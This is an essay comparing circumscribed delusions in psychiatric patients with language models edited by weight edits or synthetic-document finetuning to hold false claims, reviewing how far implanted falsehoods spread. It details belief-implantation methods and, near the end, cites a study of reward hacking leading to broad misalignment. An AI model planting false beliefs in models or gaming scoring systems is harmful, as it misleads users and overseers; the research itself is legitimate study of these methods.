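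Some patients act violently on their delusions. In *Cognitive neuropsychology and the psychological explanation of delusional belief*, Roe cites a man with psychosis who cut off his stepfather's head to look for the batteries and microfilm inside it. Another man believed he had a second head, which belonged to his wife's gynaecologist. He attacked it with an axe, then shot at it, and ended up in hospital with gunshot wounds.

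### Circumscription and the single theme

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a circumscribed delusion as one that does not lead to other beliefs, desires or intentions with related content and has no pervasive effect on behaviour. An example is a man with Capgras delusion who believes a double has replaced his wife, but neither worries about her nor looks for her. A delusion is elaborated if the person builds further beliefs around it, as when a woman with Capgras begins to suspect that her husband's double is planning to hurt her. There are many degrees between the two.

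Roe points out that circumscription covers two separate failures, inferring nothing from the delusion and doing nothing about it. The man who does not look for his wife may never have concluded that she is missing, or he may have concluded it and stayed at home anyway. We cannot tell which from his behavior alone.

Circumscription is distinct from having a single theme, though the two often occur together and are easy to confuse. The number of themes depends on what a person's delusions are about, while circumscription depends on what the delusions lead to. The woman who fears her husband's double has one theme and an elaborated delusion. Someone else might hold several unrelated bizarre beliefs without elaborating or acting on any of them. *Delusion* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2024) describes the link as very strong but not without exceptions, citing *Monothematic Delusions* (Davies, Coltheart and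 colleagues, 2001) for the point.

Roe also reports an explanation by the psychologists Tony Stone and Andrew Young of why some people isolate a delusion. On their account, the patient adopts a belief that fits a strange experience even though it conflicts with nearly everything else he knows. He lacks the caution to reject the belief, but has enough to avoid following it through, which would mean giving up many of his other beliefs. Isolation would then limit the damage, and a patient who reasoned more consistently from the same starting point would end up more deluded. If Stone and Young are right, we would expect people to isolate a belief most strictly when following it through would overturn the most other beliefs.

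### What a large set of cases shows

Most published knowledge of Capgras delusion comes from reports of single patients, and doctors tend to publish the cases they find striking. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2019) instead draws on the anonymised records of a north London mental health service, which cover more than 120,000 people. The researchers searched these records for the words "Capgras" and "misidentification". Two raters read the notes and kept a case only if a clinician had named the delusion and described a replacement, for instance by an impostor, a clone or a robot. This left 34 patients. Bell and colleagues had found 84 in an earlier search of south London records.

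In psychiatric services, Capgras is usually one delusion among several. Of these 34 patients, 25 (73.5 per cent) had other delusions and 15 had recent or current hallucinations, so as a group they do not look much like the man with one odd belief and an otherwise ordinary mind. Bell and colleagues had also found other delusions in most of their patients.

The evidence on circumscription is less direct, because Currell and colleagues do not report whether the patients searched for the missing person or called the police. They do report that some patients had drawn further conclusions from the replacement. Fourteen (41.2 per cent) thought that the impostor meant harm. Five could say who had taken the person's place, such as police officers or neighbours, and one case involved a jinn. These are minimum figures, since clinicians do not write down everything a patient thinks.

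Six patients had been verbally hostile to the supposed impostor, and the notes record no physical violence. At least eight of the 14 patients who thought an impostor meant harm therefore showed no recorded hostility. They may have acted in other ways, such as keeping their distance, but this fits Roe's point that people can draw a conclusion without acting on it.

The absence of violence is surprising, because several authors had described Capgras as a risk factor for assault and even murder. Porcher's *Delusion and Double Bookkeeping* cites a 1991 review of 260 cases of delusional misidentification, including Capgras, which found physical violence in 18 per cent. If that rate held for the London patients, the chance of finding no violent case among 34 would be about 1 in 850. Currell and colleagues suspect that the older literature exaggerates the danger because it consists mainly of single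 cases and small series. They also assume that a mental health service would record violence more carefully than most other information. However, 34 patients are too few to rule out a rate of several per cent.

The London records are also biased, because they come from a psychiatric service. Two-thirds of the patients had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related disorder six months later, and only five had a diagnosis in the group that covers dementia and brain damage. According to Roe, delusions that follow a brain injury tend to be more circumscribed than those in psychosis, and someone whose delusion followed a stroke may see a neurologist and never appear in such records. So circumscribed, monothematic delusions may exist but be rare.

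### Double bookkeeping

The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler noticed early in the twentieth century that many of his patients with schizophrenia did not act on their delusions. Patients who said they were dogs did not bark. Those who said they were kings, popes or redeemers did menial work around the asylum, and those who said they were generals did not try to command anyone. Bleuler compared this to double-entry bookkeeping, and "double bookkeeping" now means holding a delusion while speaking or acting, in other settings, as if it were false. In an example from Bortolotti and Miyazono, a man claims that the hospital nurses want to poison him but eats the food they bring.

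The psychologist Louis Sass, who revived the idea in the 1990s, describes the patient as keeping two books. The first holds ordinary beliefs, which the patient checks against what other people can see and which have their usual effects on reasoning, feeling and action. The second holds the delusion, for which he suspends both the checking and the effects. The philosopher Philip Gerrans gives the example of a person whose violent headache makes him think, "I have a brain tumour." If he enters the thought in the first book, he soon remembers being hit on the head at boxing practice and crosses it out. If he enters it in the second, he doesn't have to compare it with other explanations, so it stays.

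Some patients describe something similar. Elyn Saks, a law professor with schizophrenia, has compared her life as her illness began to two trains on parallel tracks, one carrying her studies, books and family, and the other carrying the frightening things in her mind. She says she struggled to keep them from colliding. Her description fits Stone and Young's idea that people keep a delusion apart to protect everything else, although it suggests that doing so takes continual effort.

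Daniel Paul Schreber, a German judge who spent thirteen years in asylums, believed that divine forces were changing him into a woman so that he could give birth to a new human race. In a legal brief, the superintendent of his asylum wrote that Schreber took his delusions to be unassailable truth and an adequate motive for action. Schreber agreed that he was certain of his beliefs, but rejected the claim about action with "the strongest possible 'no'". He wrote that his beliefs concerned God and the beyond, and so could never influence his behaviour in any worldly matter.

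Schreber had reason to play down the effects of his delusions, since the dispute was about his own competence. They did have some effects, as he also describes standing at a mirror, stripped to the waist and wearing jewellery, and seeing what looked like a woman's chest. But if his account is even roughly right, his delusion mostly stayed out of his daily life, and he drew many conclusions from it about nerves, rays and salvation but few about worldly affairs. Judging how isolated a delusion is therefore requires knowing whether any of the further beliefs it produces concern subjects outside it, as well as how many there are.

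A person can also doubt a belief and still act on it. Sass quotes a patient who had odd beliefs about microwaves and a brand of baked foods, along with strong fear. The patient says the beliefs were never rigid and always came with some doubt, but the patient still acted for long periods as if they were unquestionably true.

### Are delusions beliefs?

The philosophers who doubt that delusions are beliefs have a short argument:

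1. Beliefs respond to evidence, combine with other beliefs to produce new ones, and guide action.
2. Delusions do not do these things.
3. Therefore delusions are not beliefs.

Philosophers often argue that delusions are not beliefs by focusing on one feature at a time: a delusion's relation to evidence, its relation to action, or its poor fit with the person's other beliefs. These arguments all rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state counts as a belief because of what it does in the mind. Bayne (2011), in *Delusions as Doxastic States*, calls this line of argument the functional role objection ("doxastic" means "to do with belief").

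Anyone who accepts the argument that delusions are not beliefs must explain what they are instead. The philosopher Gregory Currie proposes that they are imaginings the person mistakes for beliefs. On this view, a man with Capgras imagines that his wife is an impostor, fails to notice that he is only imagining it, and sincerely reports it as something he believes. This would explain several features of delusions, because people need no evidence to imagine something, can imagine things that conflict with their beliefs, and seldom act on what they imagine, for instance by going to the police.

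A weak point in Currie's theory is the claim that the man mistakes imagining that his wife is an impostor for believing it. According to the blog essay *Imagination and delusion*, people who think they believe something normally come to believe it as a result. The man should then start to reason from the idea, and Currie needs some further explanation of why he does not. The essay adds that there is evidence that imagining things tends to lead to believing them.

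Andy Egan, another philosopher, suggests that delusions are a state with some features of belief and some of imagination, which he calls "bimagination". This fits patients who act on a delusion in some ways and ignore it in others. But Porcher doubts that the new category achieves much. Calling a state partly belief and partly imagination redescribes the patient's behaviour without explaining why that patient has this particular mixture. The psychiatrist German Berrios goes further than Currie or Egan and holds that delusions are empty speech acts, utterances that sound like claims but have no meaning. That view is hard to reconcile with patients who act on their delusions, such as a man who shoots at what he believes is his second head.

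Those who think that delusions are beliefs have replies to both premises. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie argued against the second in 2005, on the grounds that many deluded people do act on their delusions. Some people with the Cotard delusion stop eating and washing. Porcher cites a 1993 study in which 77 per cent of deluded patients had acted on their delusions in the month before they entered hospital. The rate among deluded people in general is probably lower, because acting on a delusion makes hospital admission more likely. But even a much lower rate would show that the premise is not true of all delusions.

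Bayne and Pacherie also argue that a patient's failure to act on a delusion proves little. A belief leads to action only in combination with a motive, and a patient may keep quiet because he knows that acting on the delusion could get him locked up. Many patients with schizophrenia also feel little emotion, are depressed, or have avolition (difficulty turning experience into purposeful action), so they may do little about any of their beliefs, delusional or not.

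This reply is less convincing for a person who has a single delusion and an otherwise ordinary life. A man who goes to work and does his taxes does not lack motivation in general. He would presumably call the police if his daughter failed to come home one night, so apathy cannot explain why he does not call them about his wife. Fear of the hospital might explain it, as might the faulty emotional response that first suggested the delusion. But that faulty response is to the woman in front of him, and he may still care about the wife he remembers. To apply the reply to him, we would need to know how he behaves when an ordinary belief gives him an equally strong reason to act.

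Lisa Bortolotti mainly disputes the first premise. She argues that ordinary beliefs fail the same tests, yet people still call them beliefs. Prejudices, superstitions and people's opinions of their own talents survive plenty of contrary evidence, and hypocrites regularly act against what they profess. A standard that excludes these describes an ideally rational believer, and very few human attitudes would meet it.

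The examples show that occasional failures cannot disqualify a belief, but not that any amount of failure is acceptable, and delusions seem to fail more badly than most beliefs. Bortolotti and Miyazono accept that an attitude with no influence on behaviour and no sensitivity to evidence would not be a belief. The question is then how close a particular delusion comes to that extreme, and the answer can differ between patients. Noordhof's *Doxasticism and Delusion* describes weak versions of both positions, on which some delusions involve beliefs and others some other state.

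Whether delusions are beliefs is still disputed. Dutta argues that they are in *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)*. People do use their delusions in reasoning, which supports this view, but the resistance to evidence and the double bookkeeping still need explaining. Part of the disagreement is about how to use the word "belief". Bortolotti and Miyazono distinguish revisionists, who would reserve it for attitudes that respond to evidence and guide action, from conservatives, who would go on using it loosely. The two camps can agree about everything that a patient says, infers and does. A comparison with edited models requires those separate facts, which can be collected without settling how to use the word.

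### Evidence in, consequences out

Coltheart and colleagues call delusions "encapsulated" because patients often fail to act on them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word an earlier and more exact meaning in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), where a mental system is informationally encapsulated if it can use only part of what the person knows. His best-known example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, because the visual system cannot use the knowledge that they are equal.

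Fodor was describing whole systems, such as vision, and he contrasted them with belief. *A cognitive account of belief* (Connors and Halligan, 2015) explains that he regarded the processes that determine what people believe as unencapsulated, because they draw on information from many sources. For example, a discovery in botany might change someone's mind about astronomy if the two turned out to be connected. Calling a single belief encapsulated in Fodor's sense therefore means that relevant evidence does not affect it as it normally would.

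Stephen Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) describes the opposite blockage, in which the consequences of a mental state do not spread freely to the rest of the mind. A subdoxastic state carries information and helps to produce beliefs but is not itself a belief. His examples include the grammatical rules that people use to understand sentences. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule is part of English, Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. Her own mind may use that rule every time she hears a sentence, yet she does not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. She would draw that conclusion at once if she came to believe that the rule was part of English. Stich calls states like the unconscious rule inferentially isolated because they do not combine freely with a person's beliefs to produce new ones.

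People have no conscious access to Stich's states and cannot report them, whereas a patient with the Capgras delusion will tell anyone who asks that his wife is an impostor. If his delusion is inferentially isolated, it is isolated even though he is conscious of it and can easily put it into words.

Isolation is ordinary according to a third group of theories, which hold that everyone stores beliefs in fragments and that different fragments are active at different times. David Lewis gave an example from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These cannot all be true. Lewis got by because different parts of this picture guided him on different occasions, and he corrected it once he noticed the conflict.

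Connors and Halligan describe the broader disagreement behind such examples. Holists think of beliefs as what the philosopher W. V. Quine called a web, with each belief depending on many others. Atomists think beliefs are largely independent, so a person can easily hold two that conflict. People endorse related beliefs together more often than chance would predict, which shows that beliefs are connected but not how closely. A circumscribed delusion is very strange if holism is right, but less so if minds are normally fragmented. Martin Davies and Andy Egan have suggested that delusions are particularly likely to become isolated from other beliefs, because people adopt them as an immediate response to odd data.

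Lewis still differs from a deluded patient, even if both have fragmented beliefs. Lewis corrected himself once he saw his beliefs together. Doing so did not help the young woman with Cotard delusion, who admitted that she moved and talked but still believed she was dead. Another woman said in a single interview that her husband had died four years earlier, had been cremated, and was a patient in the same hospital as her. People commonly haven't drawn a conclusion that follows from their beliefs, and this is often harmless. Still not drawing it after somebody has put the relevant beliefs side by side is a stronger sign that a belief is isolated.

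"Encapsulated belief" therefore needs a direction. Either evidence cannot get in, or consequences do not get out, or both. The two blockages are independent, which gives four combinations:

| | Consequences get out | Consequences do not get out |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence gets in | Ordinary belief: the chemist shuts at six | Phrase repeated by rote: a pupil's "E equals mc squared" |
| Evidence does not get in | Elaborated delusion: my husband's double is planning to hurt me | Circumscribed delusion: an impostor has replaced my wife, and nothing follows |

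Someone who believes that the chemist shuts at six will set off by half past five, and will change the belief on seeing a new sign on the door. The woman who believes a double has replaced her husband plans her days around the idea, but however kind he is, she keeps believing it. Another form of Bortolotti's objection is that a stubborn prejudice is like a delusion in this respect, since it also resists evidence and affects whom a person hires, trusts and sits next to.

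A phrase learned by rote is a less clear case of an isolated belief. A pupil who recites Einstein's equation without understanding it cannot use it to work anything out. If the teacher says that the formula is wrong and writes up another, the pupil will recite the new one, so in that sense evidence changes the belief easily. But only a direct correction has this effect. The results of a physics experiment would not change what the pupil recites, because the pupil does not know that they are relevant. The kind of evidence therefore matters, since a claim that disappears after "that is wrong" may still be unaffected by facts that refute it without mentioning it.

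Circumscribed delusions do not fit perfectly either, because patients who waver when someone argues with them are responding to some evidence. The cells mark extremes, and most real cases lie between them.

The same two directions apply to a model edited to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Evidence reaches this belief if the model drops it when given good reasons to, including reasons that don't mention cakes. Its consequences spread if the model infers, without being told, what else would follow from it.

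### Action and constancy

The grid leaves out two things that matter in the patients' cases, and one is action. People usually act on the conclusions they draw, but some of the London patients saw malice in an impostor without showing hostility, which suggests that a belief can influence thought more than conduct. Connors and Halligan argue that when people's words and behaviour disagree, the behaviour is likely to be better evidence of what they believe, because the function of a belief is to guide behaviour. That seems a sensible starting point, but it has exceptions. The patient who feared microwaves behaved like a firm believer but was not one. A person may also hold a belief without acting on it, because they have no motive to act or a strong motive to hide what they think.

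The other is constancy, meaning whether a belief has the same effects in different settings. According to Sullivan-Bissett, one of the few features of belief that most researchers accept is that, given the right desires, beliefs make people act across contexts. Double bookkeeping is a failure of constancy, so a patient's place in the grid may depend on where he is. He may reason at length from the delusion while talking to a psychiatrist and show no trace of it at dinner.

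Evidence from interviews needs particular caution. Roe suggests that some patients are trying to describe how things feel, and that "my wife is an impostor" begins as something closer to "it is as if my wife were an impostor". When doctors keep asking them to justify the claim, or tell them it is absurd, they may elaborate on it, or even act on it, to show how certain they are. If so, some of the consequences that an interviewer finds did not exist before the interview. This is speculative, but it is a reason to prefer signs of a delusion that appear when nobody has raised the subject.

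An integrated belief responds to evidence, informs inferences about other subjects and guides action across settings. The definition specifies "other subjects" because people like Schreber draw more and more conclusions from a delusion without those conclusions affecting much outside it. A belief can have some of these features and lack others, and two people who behave in the same way may lack different ones. A man who says that the nurses are poisoning him but eats their food may believe it the whole time and be too hungry or resigned to refuse, or he may believe it only when someone asks about the nurses. Watching him eat doesn't show which explanation is right, but asking him during the meal whether he would give the same food to a friend would help.

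## Does an edited model draw the consequences of an implanted falsehood?

A man with Capgras delusion who believes an impostor has replaced his wife, but never asks where she has gone, is not drawing the consequences of his belief. An edited model would resemble him if it stated that cakes bake at 450°F and then estimated a bakery's fuel bill as if they baked at 350°F. Researchers call the further changes that should follow from changing one fact "ripple effects". They have measured these after direct weight editing and after synthetic document finetuning (SDF), and the two methods give very different results. The arithmetic of direct weight editing explains much of its result.

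### What a weight edit changes

Suppose someone wants a model to say that Marie Curie's husband was Niels Bohr, not Pierre Curie. ROME picks a weight matrix *W* in one of the model's layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. The key that the model looks up, *k*, is the list of activations at the last token of "Marie Curie". Multiplying the matrix by it gives the value, *v*, which later layers use to produce facts about her:

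W k = v

The editing program first looks for a new value, v′, that would produce the new answer. It adjusts the model's activations little by little until "Marie Curie's husband was" leads to "Niels Bohr" with high probability. It then calculates a matrix Δ to add to *W*, so that the old key returns the new value. ROME uses this one:

Δ = (v′ − v) uᵀ / (uᵀk)

The expression uᵀk is a single number, found by multiplying the lists *u* and *k* entry by entry and adding the results. The list *u* is a version of the key *k* that gives less weight to features that many other keys share. It equals C⁻¹k, where *C* records which features occur together in the keys from a large sample of text. Δ is called a rank-one matrix because all its rows are multiples of *u*.

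The same formula gives the effect on any other key, *q*:

Δq = (v′ − v) × (uᵀq / uᵀk)

The edit therefore changes the value for each key by v′ − v times a number that depends on how closely the key resembles Marie Curie's. That number is 1 for her own key. If it is 0.3 for another name, that name's value moves three-tenths as far, and if it is 0, the value doesn't change. Nothing in the calculation represents marriage or the fact that a marriage has two partners.

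AlphaEdit adds a constraint. It collects the keys of a large body of other facts and computes a matrix *P* that turns all of them into zero, or very nearly. For a single edit, its formula simplifies to:

Δ = (v′ − v) (Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk)

The 1 comes from a penalty on large changes. If *q* is one of the protected keys, then Pq = 0, so Δq = 0 and the model retrieves the same thing as before. This protects unrelated facts, but it can also protect related ones. If the protected facts include some about Niels Bohr, the edit cannot change what the model retrieves for his name, even though the falsehood implies that he had a different wife.

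A model can retrieve the same marriage from different prompts. "Marie Curie's husband was" uses Curie's key, and "Niels Bohr's wife was" uses Bohr's. "The husband of Irène Joliot-Curie's mother was" names neither of them, so the model must first recall who the mother was. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) edit the fifth to ninth of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B. If the model identifies the mother only after the ninth layer, the computation has already passed the edited matrices, and the model must rely on whatever its later layers hold about the marriage.

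### RippleEdits

Roi Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark to test such cases. It pairs each edit with questions about facts that should change and facts that should not. Park and colleagues tried AlphaEdit, the older MEMIT, and their own method, SUIT, on 100 single edits to facts about well-known subjects. SUIT removes from the key whatever many names have in common. The table gives the share of correct answers on each of the six measures and illustrates each measure with the Marie Curie edit.

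| Measure | Example question, with the correct answer after the edit | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who was Niels Bohr's wife? (Marie Curie) | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Compositionality I | Where was Marie Curie's husband born? (Copenhagen) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Compositionality II | Who was the husband of Irène Joliot-Curie's mother? (Niels Bohr) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
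| Subject aliasing | Who was Maria Skłodowska's husband? (Niels Bohr) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Preservation | After an edit that adds a third daughter: who were the other two? (Irène and Ève) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Relation specificity | Where was Marie Curie born? (Warsaw, as before) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

AlphaEdit's scores mostly fit the arithmetic. Questions of the first compositional kind name the edited subject, so they produce the edited key. But the editing program chose the new value to make "Niels Bohr" the next words, and the question asks for his birthplace, which takes another step. The model gave the right birthplace about half the time. When the question identified the subject through another person, the model never gave the new answer. The perfect score on aliases is more surprising, since another name might have a very different key. Perhaps the early layers produce similar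 keys for two names of the same person.

A score of zero on 100 edits could be based on only a few questions, because many RippleEdits items have no question of the second compositional kind. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) avoided this problem by choosing 120 edits so that 73 had questions of each kind. In Llama 2 7B, ROME made 99 per cent of the edits successfully but still scored only 0.20 on the first kind of composition and 0.04 on the second. In GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, it scored 0.22 and 0.00.

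These failures look like a mild form of isolation. The question about Irène's mother doesn't put the relevant facts side by side. If it mentioned that the mother was Marie Curie, the name would activate the edited key, and the model should answer "Niels Bohr". A failure that a reminder can fix is closer to David Lewis's muddle over the streets of Princeton than to a delusion.

### Do newer methods spread the fact?

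Some methods from 2026 score much higher. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that their method, JNO, scores 72.1 per cent on logical generalization for Llama 3 8B, 58.2 per cent on the two kinds of composition combined, and 73.3 per cent on aliases. JNO achieves this by inserting related facts along with the requested one.

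Suppose the request is to change the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. JNO applies rules drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One rule is that the First Lady is the president's spouse, so JNO adds a second edit making Melania Trump the First Lady. It also lists facts that should stay the same, such as the capital and the currency. Because one matrix cannot easily return very different values for similar keys, JNO then chooses all the new values together and makes a single update. If the planned values no longer lead to the right answers, it leaves the model unedited, as it did for 31 of 839 requests.

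Huang and colleagues gave the same related facts to every method they compared. With these facts, AlphaEdit scored 60.5 per cent on logical generalization, against 21 per cent in the test by Park and colleagues. The two tests differ in other ways, including the number of edits, but the extra facts are an obvious reason for the gap. Huang and colleagues did not use the benchmark's questions or answers to build their lists of related facts, but their rules cover the same types of relation that the benchmark tests, so the method may have edited some of the tested facts directly.

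They acknowledge that a finite list cannot guarantee the right answer for a fact outside it, because two updates may agree on every listed fact and still disagree on an unlisted one. They suggest holding some related facts back from the edit and testing the model on those. Their results also depend on the quality of the list. When they replaced 30 per cent of its entries with facts from other requests, logical generalization fell from 72.1 to 64.8 per cent. They use the rules to infer that there is a new First Lady before the edit begins, so a correct answer does not show that the model inferred it. JNO may well still be useful to someone who wants an up-to-date model.

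One of their results seems to conflict with the low scores above. They edited only the requested fact in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (weights), and checked related facts that they had generated themselves. The edited model gave the correct new answer for 58 to 68 per cent of these, depending on the method. A likely reason is the choice of related facts. In the First Lady example, the related fact has the same subject as the edit, the United States, so it shares the edited key. The edits also spoiled 54 to 71 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same, which suggests the edits disturbed much of what the model retrieves for the subject. But disturbance alone would not produce so many correct answers, so some of the spread is probably real.

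Cao and colleagues' method, MEGA, shifts the model's activations during answering without changing its weights. It does this whenever a detector classifies the prompt as being about the edited fact. In Llama 2 7B, MEGA scored 0.25 on the second kind of composition, compared with 0.04 for ROME. MEGA acts on the middle and late layers, so it can still have an effect after the model has identified whom the question is about.

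MEGA may simply push the model towards the edit's answer, "Niels Bohr", whenever the subject comes up. A method that did this would get the question about Irène's mother right without combining any facts, because the correct answer is also "Niels Bohr". It would do badly on the question about the husband's birthplace, where the answer is "Copenhagen". In Llama 2 7B, MEGA scored only 0.07 on questions of that kind, compared with 0.20 for ROME. In GPT-2 XL it scored slightly higher than ROME on them, 0.28 against 0.22, so it may do more than push one answer.

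### Causal implications and Fermi estimates

The answers in RippleEdits are names and places that follow from an edit by strict rules. The consequences of the cake claim are looser, and a model has to reason about ovens and kitchens to reach them. Slocum and colleagues tested such consequences with two kinds of question. Causal-implication questions ask about something the claim would affect, such as temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens, without mentioning the claim. Fermi-estimate questions ask for a rough calculation of an unknown quantity, such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

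On both kinds of question, SDF models and prompted models often gave answers consistent with the falsehood, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. Slocum and colleagues found that an AlphaEdit model often adopted one aspect or consequence of a story without the rest. They had turned every clause of the universe context into an edit, and adding more rewordings of each clause did not consistently improve the results. So supplying related facts seems to help when the model is tested on those facts or similar ones, but much less when it has to reason from them. Part of the problem may again be that stories fit badly into the format that weight editing requires.

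Even the unedited model tends to favor the false version of events after its knowledge cutoff, so the other three plausibility classes are better tests of how far a falsehood spreads. Even an egregious falsehood can affect a model's other beliefs. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

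However, a model's answer can match the falsehood without any inference. SDF models bring up their implanted subject somewhat more often than the unaltered model does, even after the measures to prevent this. If a model answers the question about kitchen safety by recommending gloves rated for a 450°F oven, the judge will probably count the answer as matching the falsehood, but the model may only have recalled the figure because the question mentioned bakeries. Fermi estimates are better evidence if the final number shifts in the direction the falsehood implies, such as when the edited model gives a bigger maintenance budget than the unaltered one.

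The variety of the training documents also makes a large difference. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the universe context. Variety hardly affected how models did on direct questions about the claim, but models trained on varied documents did much better on questions about its consequences. Direct questions are therefore a poor guide to how far a claim has spread, because a model can repeat the claim and still make little use of it elsewhere.

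The researchers conclude that varied documents force the model to connect the claim with what it already knows. That may be right, but varied documents also state more of the claim's consequences. A set that includes a trade magazine, an insurance form and a repair manual probably mentions oven wear somewhere, and the model could be recalling that. The paraphrases partly test this explanation, because the universe context itself includes some of the claim's implications. Models that read those implications 40,000 times still did worse on the questions about consequences.

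A smaller change to the recipe had a similar effect. When Slocum and colleagues stopped masking the marker at the start of each document, the implanted claims weakened, especially on causal implications and on the test where the model compares a true account with a false one.

### A probe study that found less spread

A smaller study measured spread inside two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model treats a statement as true. The researcher built the probe by subtracting the average activations for a set of false statements from the average for a set of true ones. The difference, *w*, is a direction from "false" to "true". For a new statement with activations *a*, the probe computes the dot product wᵀa and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The training statements were about translations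 from Spanish to English, and in the 8B model the probe was right about 93.5 per cent of the time on other subjects.

The researcher then used SDF to implant three of the egregious claims: the cake claim, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that mathematical results depend on one's location. For each claim, a language model wrote 20 statements that the claim would make more likely but not certain. For the dwarf planet, one statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. The researcher checked the statements by hand and removed any that restated the claim. The test set also included denials of the consequences, such as that schools had not updated their curricula, and unrelated statements as a control.

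| Model | Claim | Probe's reading of the claim, before and after | Average change in consequences | Average change in their denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Cakes | 0.27 → 0.80 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| 3B | Dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| 3B | Mathematics | 0.68 → 0.89 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| 8B | Cakes | 0.09 → 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| 8B | Dwarf planet | 0.85 → 0.94 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
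| 8B | Mathematics | 0.40 → 0.94 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The cake claim in the 8B model is the most striking case. The reading for the claim rose by 0.38, but the readings for its consequences did not rise at all, which is the pattern we would expect inside the model under circumscription. The 3B model seems to do better, since its readings for the consequences rose by 0.27. But the readings for their denials should have fallen by the same amount, and they fell by only 0.06. The edit also shifted the 3B model's readings for unrelated statements, so part of the rise may be a general drift towards "true".

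To judge whether −0.02 is too small, one needs to know how much the consequences should have moved. If the probe's readings are treated as probabilities, and the link between the claim and the consequence stays the same, the rule is:

change in consequence = change in claim × (probability of consequence if the claim is true − probability if it is false)

Suppose each consequence of the cake claim has a probability of 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The claim rose by 0.38, so its consequences should rise by 0.38 × 0.5, or 0.19. If the link is weak and the two probabilities differ by only 0.1, the consequences should rise by about 0.04, which would be hard to distinguish from the observed result with 20 statements. The study did not measure the strength of the link. In the 8B model, the dwarf planet claim rose by only 0.09, so even a perfect link could not have moved its consequences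 by more than that. The mathematics claim is therefore the fairest test in the larger model, and there the consequences and their denials both moved as they should.

The reading for the cake claim also ended at 0.47, just below even odds. By this measure the 8B model had not fully accepted the claim, so it is less surprising that the readings for the claim's consequences did not change.

### What could reconcile the two?

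Model size is the most obvious difference. Slocum and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as the larger model in the probe study. A larger model may be better at working out what follows from a claim. But in the probe study, the larger model spread the cake claim less than the smaller one did, which counts against this explanation. Sutradhar and Roger also used a model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, and found that it could reason from implanted claims on causal and Fermi questions. Slocum and colleagues compared models from 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones held implanted claims at least as firmly. They asked only direct questions in this comparison, so it does not show whether larger models draw more consequences.

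The kind of question probably matters more. The probe takes one reading as the model processes a finished statement, while a Fermi question lets the model write out its reasoning and build on each step. A model might not connect 450°F with oven wear until it is asked, then recall the temperature, reason that hotter ovens wear out faster, and raise its estimate. Similarly, someone who believes that the chemist shuts at six has not worked out in advance everything that follows from it. If the edited model works in the same way, the probe study and the behavioural tests may both be right, because the model could derive the consequences when it needed them without having them in place beforehand.

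Another possible explanation is that the training documents stated the consequences. This would explain the good results of Slocum and colleagues, but not obviously the poor results of the probe study, which also trained its models on tens of thousands of synthetic documents per claim. It could explain the difference only if the documents covered the behavioural questions better than they covered the probe's statements.

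Sutradhar and Roger tested their prompt-conditioned model on claims for which it had seen no documents. On causal and Fermi questions, it reasoned from a claim in the tag nearly as often as an ordinary SDF model trained on that claim, except for events after the knowledge cutoff, where it more often named the prompt as its source. Nobody had written out the consequences of these claims for the model, so it must have worked out many of them itself. However, the claim was in its prompt, and it wrote out its reasoning before answering. That is easier than retrieving a claim from the weights when the question doesn't mention it.

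Finally, SDF may be better at adding links between ideas than at replacing them. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task properly. Models that learn to reward hack can start to misbehave in many other ways. To try to break this link, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models came to describe reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned when later training taught them to do it.

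Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF predictably steers what a model learns later when it inserts a new association, but has trouble overriding an existing one. The cake claim conflicts with everything the model has read about baking at 350°F, and each consequence may have its own support in ordinary text. A claim about a new drug or treaty conflicts with less of what the model has read. The probe study only partly fits this explanation. The claim that mathematics varies by place conflicts with even more of what the model knows than the cake claim does, yet its consequences rose more in the 8B model. They rose less in the 3B model, and three claims are too few to settle the matter.

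### How far does an ordinary fact spread?

All these results should be compared with how far real knowledge spreads, because belief depth is itself defined by comparison with real knowledge. Real knowledge may not spread very far. A language model that learns a fact in one direction may be unable to use it in the other, a weakness known as the reversal curse. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, could often name a celebrity's mother but was much less likely to name the celebrity when given the mother's name. No one had edited GPT-4, yet this is the same kind of failure as not knowing whom Niels Bohr married.

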